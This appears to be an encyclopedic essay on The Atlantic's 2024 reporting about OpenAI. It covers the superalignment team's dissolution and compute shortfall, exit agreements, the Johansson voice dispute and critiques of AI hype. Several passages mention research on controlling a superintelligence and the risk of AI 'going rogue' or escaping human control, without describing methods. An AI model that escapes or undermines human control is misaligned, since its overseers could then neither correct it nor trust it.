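# The Atlantic's coverage of OpenAI and AI risk in 2024

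## The magazine, its writers and the OpenAI safety resignations of May 2024

The Atlantic is an American magazine of politics, culture and ideas that first appeared in Boston in 1857. Throughout 2024 its technology writers closely covered OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and their coverage was mostly critical. Charlie Warzel, a staff writer, wrote essays about technology companies and life online, Matteo Wong reported on the AI industry, and Damon Beres edited and wrote for the technology section. On 29 May 2024 the magazine announced a deal to license its articles to OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, the two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI had resigned on the same day.

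OpenAI makes generative AI, software that learns from large amounts of existing text, images or sound (its training data) and then produces more. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative system that learns by predicting text. Such models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is a system far more capable than any human. Nobody had built either in 2024, and much of the disagreement between the magazine's writers and OpenAI's own dissenters was about how seriously to take them.

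### What "AI risk" meant

People used the phrase "AI risk" for both catastrophic risk and present harms, often in the same article. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or causes harm on the scale of human extinction. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Present harms are those that AI products already cause, such as the use of work without consent, false information and lost jobs.

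A few days after Altman signed the statement, Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, contrasted the risk of extinction with AI's present harms, such as racist facial recognition, biased medical diagnoses and financial scams. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told him that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said it drew attention away from problems people could start working on now. Wong also interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had signed the statement sincerely, and acknowledged that some other signatories seemed sincere too. But he concluded that the AI apocalypse "remains science fiction".

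Another worry was about who makes the decisions. If a handful of people at one company decide, and nobody outside can check or trust them, that is a risk however capable the technology turns out to be. Karen Hao, a contributing writer at The Atlantic, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that nearly everyone in the world was watching OpenAI from the sidelines with no say, while three board members could redirect the development of AI. People can share this worry even if they think extinction is nonsense, though several of those who left OpenAI held it because they thought extinction was likely.

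### The superalignment team and its end

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the superalignment team, a research group that would work out how people could control a superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that it had no solution for steering such a system and "preventing it from going rogue". It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being access to the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models.

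Four months later the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI fired Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. Most of the staff threatened to quit, investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. According to Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Sutskever never returned to work and had no further role in directing the superalignment research.

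On Tuesday 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. In a warm farewell, he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Moon (2024), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, reported that Leike followed within hours. Leike's full explanation that day was "I resigned", as quoted by Fortune (2024).

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and short of compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, relayed Bloomberg's report of the same day that OpenAI had dissolved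 the team and would fold its work into other research. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team.

Four days later Kahn reported that the superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Its allocation came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but leadership routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

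The promise was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledged amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. Nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not strictly broken its promise by May 2024, but that defence is hard to use because the company disbanded the team in the first year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

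Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike that weekend in a joint note, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated as a public attempt at reassurance. They thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to increase with the stakes of each new model. But the safety work they described differed from his, with more emphasis on rigorously testing models under development and less on theories for controlling future ones.

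### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The news site Vox explained the same week why so few of the people leaving had said anything. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, or even to acknowledge that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For many, this was most of what they owned. The Decoder reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, gave up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing.

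Altman replied that he had not known of the provision, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's shares. A spokesperson later said the company had released all former employees from the non-disparagement clause and removed it from future paperwork. A bland farewell from someone bound by such a clause is weak evidence of contentment. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* raised this point about Sutskever's farewell. Kokotajlo's statement that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" is stronger evidence of his views, because he had a financial reason not to make it.

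On 4 June 2024, thirteen people signed a public letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from other firms. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that the companies' unusual governance structures could not fix this. They wanted protection for employees who raise concerns, and meaningful independent oversight. Their lawyer had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021.

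### What The Atlantic printed

The magazine seems to have printed little about the resignations at the time. Moon's roundup for Semafor, published the morning after the exits, lists The Atlantic among its sources, but the sentence it quotes is about Sutskever's "aborted coup" of November 2023 and the irony that the coup may have helped a profit-driven conglomerate build the first very dangerous AI. The quotation probably comes from an article published around the time of the coup.

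Warzel's *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (2024) appeared on 21 May, the same day as Kahn's investigation. It responds to Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. Warzel argues that OpenAI behaves as though its mission excuses it from asking permission, which is the most direct form of the worry about who decides. He does not mention Sutskever, Leike or the superalignment team.

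The omission is odder than it looks, because one of the two employees Warzel quotes to illustrate "the unvarnished logic of OpenAI" had already quit when the article ran. The quotes come from a video posted the previous autumn, in which Jeff Wu says there is something "deeply unfair" about a small group building AGI and taking everyone's jobs, and Kokotajlo answers that AGI will create enormous wealth. Kokotajlo had resigned over whether anyone should trust OpenAI with AGI, and Wu had also left by August. Warzel was right that both men had described the company's reasoning with unusual candour, but he presented two of its dissenters as its representatives.

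Wong (2024) supplied the missing account two weeks later, the day after the "right to warn" letter. *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* covers the disbanded team, Leike's posts, Fortune's finding and the exit agreements in a few paragraphs. Wong interviewed William Saunders, a signatory of the letter who had worked on superalignment and resigned before Leike did. An OpenAI spokesperson cited product launches that the company had delayed until safeguards were ready. Saunders responded that "no one should trust the company saying that they've done this process properly".

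As his title suggests, Wong saw OpenAI as behaving like other large technology companies. He called the dangers that worried Leike and Saunders "largely speculative" and complained that misinformation, bias and lost jobs "tend to vanish in these discussions". He accepted the insiders' evidence about the company but set aside most of their reason for caring. Saunders gave him some grounds for this by asking for a right to warn "no matter what your concern is". But if superintelligence is a fantasy, denying the superalignment team enough chips was little more than a broken promise, and the people who gave up money and jobs over it look a little foolish. The magazine's tone had shifted by August 2025, when it ran *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) under a line calling the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss".

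The Atlantic's best work on the conflict came before the resignations. Hao and Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" on 19 November 2023, two days after the board fired Altman, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. They traced the split to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. One faction saw ChatGPT's success as a reason to launch more products faster. Another, many of whose members feared catastrophic risk, watched a hundred million people use it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and concluded that the company should slow down. Altman and Brockman leaned toward the first group, and Sutskever increasingly leaned toward the second.

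In passages that The Atlantic printed from these interviews, many members of the alignment team, which worked on getting models to follow instructions and not to hallucinate, were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI had launched GPT-4, its main model of 2023. They thought they had not done enough safety work on it. Managers moved people from an already small trust-and-safety staff off work on other kinds of abuse, and some employees struggled with their mental health. Leike made much the same complaint six months later, in May 2024. Hao had half expected it. She told Hendrix that, with Altman restored and both factions still at the company, she was "looking for the seams to possibly burst again".

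### Neglected safety, or an ordinary dispute

The most direct interpretation of the resignations is that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously and that the people best placed to know left because of it. Salib (2024) argued this within a week in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, on the legal site Lawfare. Futurism's *Safety Theater* reported a podcast interview in which Saunders compared the company to the Titanic, which had too few lifeboats. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout, and spoke of a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks.

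In May 2025 The Atlantic ran an extract from Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. In the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Hao reports that before Altman was fired, he appeared to be trying to get around safety processes for the sake of speed, and that Sutskever told board members Altman should not have his "finger on the button for AGI". According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker made a similar case in 2026 using Sutskever's memos and Dario Amodei's notes. Both men are interested parties, since they had fallen out with Altman and Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, but they wrote these documents while they worked at OpenAI.

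The alternative is that a fast-growing company had a fight over chips and priorities, and one side lost. There is a fair amount to be said for it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman in November 2023, wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", a statement that Read Max preserved in its timeline of that weekend. A law firm's later review also found that the firing had nothing to do with product safety, at least according to OpenAI's own summary; the review itself is not public. One of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips went back to its beginning, which counts against the idea that Altman's allies were punishing Sutskever. (Five others said it got worse after November.)

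Both leaders still wanted to build powerful AI, but elsewhere and on other terms. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, in a job that Fortune (2024) found almost identical to his old one, and Sutskever announced his own company in June.

Some critics went further and doubted that the departed researchers' subject deserved the resources at all. Goldman cites the leading AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought that the fear of extinction was overhyped and that AGI was decades away. When another group of executives left that September, Hyperdimensional's *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition* complained that the safety community "cynically seizes the narrative" whenever there is drama at OpenAI.

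These interpretations overlap, because a dispute over resources that the safety researchers keep losing is more or less what neglect would look like from the inside. The 20% figure favors neglect, since OpenAI chose and publicly announced it, and six sources agree that the team got far less than that. But neither Leike's posts nor Kahn's reporting identifies a product that hurt anyone because the superalignment team lacked chips, a limit that the "Titanic" comparison hides. Both were about readiness for systems that did not yet exist. Altman eventually told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, a remark highlighted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, but this does not settle much.

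In September 2024 OpenAI set up a small mission alignment team to promote its founding goal, and in early 2026 it disbanded that team too and moved the seven staff elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company put safety and research under a single vice president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described this as one of a long series of such departures. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risk. OpenAI disputes that and told Constantin (2026) that the team remains (*OpenAI preparedness team*).

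## The Scarlett Johansson dispute and the argument about consent

On 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud. It answered in a voice called Sky, which reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant named Samantha in the 2013 film *Her*. A week later, Johansson accused OpenAI of pursuing a voice like hers after she had refused to let the company use her own. Warzel treated the dispute as an example of how the whole industry behaves. His argument therefore depends both on what OpenAI did to Johansson and on whether everyone else is in her position.

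### What each side said

The two sides agree on most of the dates. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), Altman spoke with Johansson on 11 September 2023 about voicing ChatGPT, and she declined through her agent a week later. On 10 May 2024 he contacted her team to ask whether she would reconsider. (Johansson says this was two days before the launch, but by OpenAI's dates it was three.) They had not spoken again when GPT-4o came out, and on launch day Altman posted the word "her" on X. Johansson's lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the Sky voice, as NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) first reported. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, and Johansson went public the next day.

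Johansson and OpenAI disagree about intent. *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky* reproduces her account in full. She wrote that Altman wanted her to voice the system because she would be "comforting to people", that his one-word post "insinuated that the similarity was intentional", and that OpenAI took Sky down "reluctantly", after the letters. OpenAI replied that Altman had offered to make her a sixth voice alongside the existing five. Altman said that OpenAI had cast Sky's actor before approaching Johansson, that nobody had intended a resemblance, and that the company was pausing the voice out of respect for her.

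Sky was also older than most of the coverage implied. ChatGPT users had been able to choose the voice since 25 September 2023, nearly eight months before the dispute. Warzel incorrectly wrote that OpenAI "debuted Sky" two days after Altman's last approach to Johansson. The error makes the sequence look more like retaliation for a refusal than it was. OpenAI did introduce a new model in May, which could detect emotion and sing on command, and which spoke flirtatiously with staff during the demonstration.

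### The actor behind Sky

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* described the casting on 22 May, the day after Warzel's article appeared. OpenAI's flyer had asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging" voices. More than 400 people auditioned in under a week in May 2023. The casting team narrowed them to 14, and OpenAI picked five, who recorded in San Francisco that June and July. The reporters listened to the Sky actor's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky's voice in ChatGPT. Her agent, who spoke anonymously, said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actor. Joanne Jang, who led the work on how OpenAI's models behave, said that Murati alone made the final decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the process.

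This is good evidence that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice, but weaker evidence about what anyone intended. OpenAI supplied the documents, the agent had a client to protect, and someone choosing among 400 voices could have wanted one like Johansson's without saying so. The blogger thezvi, in *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, pointed out that with so many auditions OpenAI could have found a close soundalike by selection alone. He also relayed a journalist's recollection that she had told an OpenAI executive in September 2023 that Sky sounded like Johansson, and that the executive had denied any intent. So somebody at the company knew about the likeness for months. In March 2024 OpenAI had itself recommended that anyone releasing synthetic voices widely keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

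The casting records also leave a gap because they cover 2023, and the actors did further work for GPT-4o after that. If the flirting was part of what reminded people of Samantha, a 2023 voice test can't show whether someone tuned the delivery later. Murati told NPR that the model's tone was "not preset" and depended on how people talked to it. She also said she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people made the comparison.

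At NPR's request, speech researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), but the researchers' models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her. Sky and Johansson had the same estimated vocal tract length, though Sky's voice was slightly higher and more expressive, and Johansson's was breathier. The researchers concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reported that a deepfake detection company found no match, though its chief executive said that only OpenAI could know for certain what it had trained on.

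The Atlantic also published a dissent, "OpenAI Should Have Gone Way Beyond Scarlett Johansson", which found the likeness weak. The Arizona results are compatible with both that opinion and Johansson's. Sky was one of a fairly small group of similar voices that included Johansson's, and a listener who had just seen Altman's post would naturally think of her first.

### Copying, imitating and evoking

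Many people who were angry at OpenAI in May conflated three accusations: that it had copied recordings of Johansson, that it had imitated her voice, and that it had evoked a character she played.

Kristelia García, a law professor, said in Georgetown University's *OpenAI v. Scarlett Johansson?* that using someone's actual voice without permission is clearly illegal, while using a soundalike is trickier and depends on the state. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI copied Johansson's recordings, and the actor's voice test is strong evidence that it didn't.

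Hiring someone to imitate a person's voice can also be illegal. *Can someone own a voice?*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, explains the right of publicity, which lets people sue those who exploit their identity for profit. In the 1980s Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car advertisement. When she refused, Ford hired one of her backup singers to sound like her, and Midler sued and won. Tom Waits won a similar case against Frito-Lay over a Doritos advertisement, and thezvi quotes a report that the jury awarded him $2.475 million.

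Commentators immediately compared the dispute to Midler's case, but the order of events was different. Ford asked Midler, was refused, and then hired an imitator, whereas OpenAI hired and recorded its actor before asking Johansson. García told Georgetown University that OpenAI had no strong legal argument, especially because it had negotiated with Johansson before making the soundalike, but OpenAI's dates put the recording first. Platformer had made a similar claim before the casting records came out, writing that Johansson declined and the company went ahead with the closest voice it could get. There is also no sign of an instruction to imitate anybody. Still, an intellectual property lawyer told The Washington Post that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson would all hurt OpenAI before a jury. The second approach, days before the launch, raises the question of whether OpenAI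 wanted Sky to sound like her. Altman may simply have wanted a star as an additional voice, but that does not explain his post.

Altman's post named the film and not the actress, which best fits an attempt to evoke a character. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, thought OpenAI was trying to recall Samantha more than Johansson. If so, the film's owner may have a copyright claim, and Johansson may have no claim at all.

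A court seems unlikely to resolve the dispute. Johansson's lawyers sent letters asking for an explanation, but she does not appear to have sued. Sidebottom (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson's Fight Against OpenAI*, thought a ruling was improbable once OpenAI had withdrawn the voice, and considered Johansson's claim stronger as an objection to unethical business decisions than as a clear right-of-publicity case. A congressional subcommittee invited Johansson to testify, according to the ABA Journal. In November 2025, von Keitz (2025), in *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?*, still described the issues as in dispute.

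### Warzel's argument, premise by premise

In Warzel's account, OpenAI wanted something from Johansson, she said no, and the company went ahead anyway. He says generative AI works the same way, because companies train it on material scraped from the internet, mostly without asking the people who made it. When pressed, the companies deflect, and Warzel thinks they imply that superintelligence is too important for "prosaic concerns such as copyright and attribution". He takes their message to the public to be that this is happening whether people like it or not.

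Warzel calls this outlook "manifest destiny", a phrase dating from the 1840s, when American expansionists used it for the belief that the United States was bound to spread across the continent. It served to justify taking land from Native Americans and Mexico. The comparison implies both that the expansion is inevitable and that the people carrying it out are entitled to what they take. Warzel emphasizes inevitability in his subtitle and turns to entitlement in his last line, where he writes that people who think the future has always been theirs do not regard building it as theft. People often hold both ideas, but can hold either without the other.

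The premise about Johansson needs the most correction. If the casting records are right, OpenAI used the voice of an actor who had agreed to it, and by its own account paid her above the top market rate. The actor wrote in a statement that the backlash "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice". A rule that let Johansson veto every similar voice would take work away from her. A narrower complaint still holds. Altman asked twice for Johansson's association with his product, did not get it, and then used some of it anyway in a one-word post. The casting records don't answer that complaint, because he made the post publicly. Warzel hedged his account with "allegedly" and "if true" and reported Altman's denial, but he wrote before the casting evidence was available, and his framing assumed the worse version of events.

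The premise about training data is much better supported, and it doesn't depend on Johansson's case. The same Washington Post article that cleared OpenAI of copying her noted that AI companies had only recently begun to get permission for the work they train on. The courts have to decide whether that permission is legally required or whether fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, covers the training. But Warzel's point is about consent, and the facts mostly support him. Johansson's case is a misleading example in one respect, because OpenAI asked her and backed down when she complained, which didn't happen for most of the writers and artists whose work went into the models.

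Warzel bases his claim that OpenAI uses the size of its mission to excuse its conduct on a 2023 profile of Altman by Warzel's colleague Ross Andersen. Andersen observed that voters had a say in the Apollo missions, and that Altman was going "full throttle forward" without waiting for anything similar. Altman told Andersen that people in liberal democracies should cheer for OpenAI's success over that of authoritarian governments. This is decent evidence that Altman thinks the stakes justify hurrying, but not that he thinks they justify ignoring copyright, and Warzel quotes nobody at OpenAI who says so. A more ordinary explanation is that the material was free to scrape, the law was unsettled and competitors were doing it too. A grand mission may make such behaviour easier to live with, but companies also behave this way without one. Ford and Frito-Lay imitated singers who had not agreed to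 it in order to sell a car and corn chips.

The remaining message is that nobody can refuse. Johansson did refuse, and OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week of the demonstration. But she is a powerful and influential celebrity, as Warzel pointed out that same week in an NPR interview, *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy*. He called the episode a "wake-up call" because people would wonder what a company willing to do this to her might do to "little old me". An unknown illustrator could not put the same pressure on OpenAI by sending two letters, as Johansson did. In his article, Warzel also quotes a technology executive who compared publishers' licensing deals to a hostage situation, in which publishers take a small fee because the companies would scrape their sites anyway. Some proposed remedies would not let creators refuse either. García favours a compulsory licence, under which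 AI companies would pay creators a set rate for copyrighted work but would not need their permission.

### What Wu and Kokotajlo meant

Warzel's most memorable evidence is the video with Jeff Wu and Daniel Kokotajlo. A Dutch group of effective altruists posted it in autumn 2023. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good and takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously. In the video, three OpenAI employees answered questions, including one about AGI making jobs obsolete. Wu called this prospect "deeply unfair" and said of the people building AI that "in some sense, there's nothing you can do to stop them right now". He suggested raising awareness, getting governments to care, or "join us and have one of the few remaining jobs". He finished with "I don't know; it's rough." Kokotajlo added that AGI would make everyone incredibly wealthy if the wealth was distributed, even if not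 quite equally.

To his credit, Warzel prints these remarks at length, so readers can check his interpretation against them. He summarises Wu as saying that you can fight this but cannot stop it, so you had better get on board. That summary omits Wu's "right now" and his mention of governments. Wu was describing a situation he thought unjust and listing the few things that might change it. Kokotajlo's remark is closer to a justification, as Warzel calls it, but Kokotajlo made it conditional with an "if". He later told Goldman that his concerns about OpenAI's culture, and his first thoughts of leaving, dated from before the board crisis of November 2023. So he was probably having doubts at about the time of the video, and readers would have understood his remark differently if Warzel had added that he had since quit.

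Warzel could reasonably reply that people can work on a project that worries them, and that Wu stayed at OpenAI for months after calling it unfair. Altman shared Wu's premise about jobs, having told The Atlantic in July 2023 that "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", a remark that Fortune (2024) quoted. Kokotajlo later told Goldman that incentives and majority opinion shape what seems reasonable inside an AI company, so it is no surprise when the staff conclude that their own company should win the race. Wu's joke about the last remaining jobs is also more uncomfortable in light of later reporting. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of a 2026 interview with a writer who studies AI workers, lists among their motives a belief that the technology is inevitable and a wish to escape a "permanent underclass". Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation,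 that most people have no chance of escaping it by getting a job at OpenAI.

The quotations support part of Warzel's case. Two people inside OpenAI thought that a small group could remake everyone's working life and that the public had no way to stop it for the moment. But "manifest destiny" also requires a sense of entitlement, and Wu expressed the opposite. Warzel came close to Wu's position that week when he told NPR that successful lawsuits might slow the industry down a little, but that he did not know "if we're going to be able to stop it" while there were investors, users and money to be made. Neither his remark nor Wu's should be read as approval of OpenAI.

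## Skepticism about generative AI and how it has held up

By the end of May 2024, Warzel doubted that anyone could stop the AI industry. Over the next seven months he and Wong published three articles about whether its products deserved so much attention in the first place. All three are skeptical, but the word covers at least four different claims:

- AI products are unreliable.
- The capabilities that companies promise will not arrive, or nobody can check whether they will.
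- Companies are imposing AI on people who never asked for it.
- Talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, serves the companies.

People tend to accept or reject these criticisms together, though they are largely independent. A company can add a model to search results for people who didn't ask for it even if the model can prove theorems, and it can profit from fear of AI even if that fear is justified.

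Warzel's *This Is What It Looks Like When AI Eats the World*, from June 2024, is mainly about AI being imposed on people and continues his "manifest destiny" argument from the month before. According to Best of AI's summary (2024), he described AI spreading rapidly through whole industries, especially the media, as Meta and OpenAI introduced chatbots and other features. He again compared publishers' deals to a hostage negotiation, and he worried that AI could come to control the flow of information online, a concern close to Beres's doubts about chatbots as news sources. These objections don't depend on the technology being bad, since a chatbot that answered every question well would take more readers away from the sites it learned from.

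### The health coach

A month later, in *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith* (2024), Warzel examined what the companies were promising. He had interviewed Altman and the entrepreneur Arianna Huffington, who had just announced a company, Thrive AI Health, in a Time op-ed. Its main product would be a "hyper-personalized AI health coach" that used a person's health data to give advice and reminders. A busy diabetic, for example, might get medication reminders and recipes. The founders said the coach might also suggest replacing a third afternoon soda with water and lemon. They compared their plan to the New Deal and called the company "critical infrastructure" for a remade health-care system.

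Neither founder could tell Warzel whether the product would be an app, a chatbot or a voice assistant, and it had no launch date. He called it vaporware, a product that exists only as a concept.

Warzel's doubts about reliability were more specific. He pointed out that generative AI could not yet reliably cite its own sources, and that some people were already using ChatGPT to diagnose themselves. Altman and Huffington replied that hallucinations were now much less of a problem, and that a coach trained on peer-reviewed science and limited to advice about habits would give good recommendations. Warzel thought the coach could still hallucinate. He also asked what would happen if an employer misused the data, and Altman suggested that society might one day recognise an "AI privilege" similar to doctor-patient privilege.

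Altman was a better forecaster than Warzel on whether people would confide in chatbots. Warzel doubted that anyone except ChatGPT's keenest users would trust a chatbot with intimate information, while Altman said people were surprisingly willing. A year later, Warzel was writing about people who regarded chatbots as romantic partners. People's willingness to confide in a chatbot doesn't mean that doing so is safe.

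### Faith or extrapolation

Warzel used Thrive to make a wider argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Most talk about AI's greatest capabilities concerns a future that nobody can inspect.
2. Companies treat present faults, such as hallucinations, as kinks that later models will fix.
3. People therefore judge a product partly by what it seems to foreshadow, and a product that does not exist gives critics nothing specific to test.
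4. When a product disappoints, its makers can move the promise further into the future.
5. So whether people accept the promise comes down to how much they want to believe it, and whether they trust those making it.

Warzel calls this faith. He thinks faith can motivate progress, but he objects to blind faith, which gives a lot of leverage to those who stand to profit. Alang (2024) had already made the religious comparison in May in *AI Is a False God*, warning that the real threat from superintelligence was falling for the hype.

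People who expected better models had evidence, which weakens the argument. Researchers had measured scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly regularly as developers add data and computing power. Broader abilities had also improved with scale, if less smoothly, so expecting the next generation to be better was an extrapolation from past results and didn't require faith. Warzel partly concedes this when he says, in a parenthesis, that many of the models had indeed improved. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, reasoned from the surprising results of scale to another leap "soon", in which AI would build on AI to solve harder problems and check for its own mistakes. That turned out to be a decent description of what came next.

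Warzel has a reply available. The record supported the claim that the next model would predict text better and probably do more. Thrive's founders needed something much stronger, namely that better models would reduce chronic disease and health-care costs, and no scaling law covers whether people give up soda. Trends also break. In November 2024 a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) announced that generative models were not getting exponentially better after all, citing a report that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model was not much better at coding than GPT-4. Altman had told his staff in May to expect a significant improvement, according to a report quoted in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*

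The "faith" argument is weak as a criticism of the expectation that models would improve, but fairly strong as a criticism of Thrive. The company's fate could not settle the wider question, because its failure would be weak evidence about the models, and its app could become popular without making anyone healthier.

### Wong on o1

Wong's *The GPT Era Is Already Ending* appeared in December 2024, the day after OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. He was less dismissive than Warzel. He thought OpenAI's rhetoric sounded like its usual hype, but several independent researchers told him that o1 was a real departure.

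Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, told Wong that in ordinary language models "prediction leads to understanding", since a model has to learn something about plot to continue a story. Wong found some support for this in an early OpenAI program that had only learned to predict the text of Amazon reviews but could also tell whether a review was positive. But by late 2024 developers were reportedly running short of good text, and making the models bigger no longer reliably made them more capable.

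OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, so Wong pieced together a likely account from outside researchers. The company probably started with a model in the style of GPT-4 and gave it an enormous number of problems, with feedback on its attempts. The model thus learned which approaches tend to reach a right answer, whereas before it had learned which words people tend to write. It tries several approaches before answering, and does better on hard questions when it has more time. OpenAI could now improve results by using more computing power for either training or answering. Wong compared the old models to parrots and the new ones to rats in a maze, which Chen called "a good first approximation".

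Wong's best evidence against the hype was a result OpenAI had boasted about. An o1 model had beaten most human entrants in a coding test that allowed 50 submissions for each problem, but it needed 10,000 submissions to do so. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Wong had also interviewed in 2023, said that this was "back to a million monkeys typing for a million years" and producing Shakespeare.

Bender is right that the contest was unfair, since the model had 200 times as many tries as the people. Her analogy describes o1 itself less well, because monkeys type at random and never improve, while o1's training makes good attempts more likely. Someone would also have to search the monkeys' pages for *Hamlet*, whereas a computer can check answers to a coding test with almost no effort. Making thousands of attempts is therefore a real strength when a machine can easily check each answer, but it isn't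 much use when nobody can.

Wong wrote that o1's gains were confined to subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a solution can be confirmed, and that nobody has an objective rubric for poetry or empathy. He therefore thought o1 might be further from general intelligence than ChatGPT was. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* started from the same fact but was more enthusiastic, concluding that these models would become "narrowly superhuman" at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

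He had other reservations. Researchers at Apple had found that irrelevant details could lead the model to make mistakes. It miscalculated the price of some bread and muffins when the question included the buyer's plan to donate a few of them. Steady gains on a hard mathematics exam required exponentially more computing power. And OpenAI could keep raising money on its ambitions whether or not its technology was intelligent.

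### Warzel's "good enough"

*AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025) opened with the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interviewing a chatbot that imitated Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the Parkland school shooting. Oliver's parents had helped make the chatbot to campaign for gun control. Warzel was disgusted by the interview but could not bring himself to judge the parents. He thought this mixture of shock, confusion and ambivalence was the defining emotion of the generative-AI era.

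The article, published in August 2025, partly revised Warzel's view of the year before. He called AI tools useful in certain contexts and "truly helpful" for coding. He suggested that generative AI might be "just good enough", useful to many people without being revolutionary, rather than either a god or vaporware. He worried that society might pollute the internet, reorganise the economy and hand over large parts of its thinking for a technology that never came close to its grandest promises.

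He still complained that the industry sets the terms of debate by always talking about the future, but he then made a forecast himself. He wrote that the models "don't think" but only predict and arrange pieces of language, and that there was little compelling evidence that they would evolve without a huge leap in research. Eight months earlier, Wong had described a candidate for that leap in the same magazine, models that reason through problems. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reported that during 2025 most new large language models came to do this by default.

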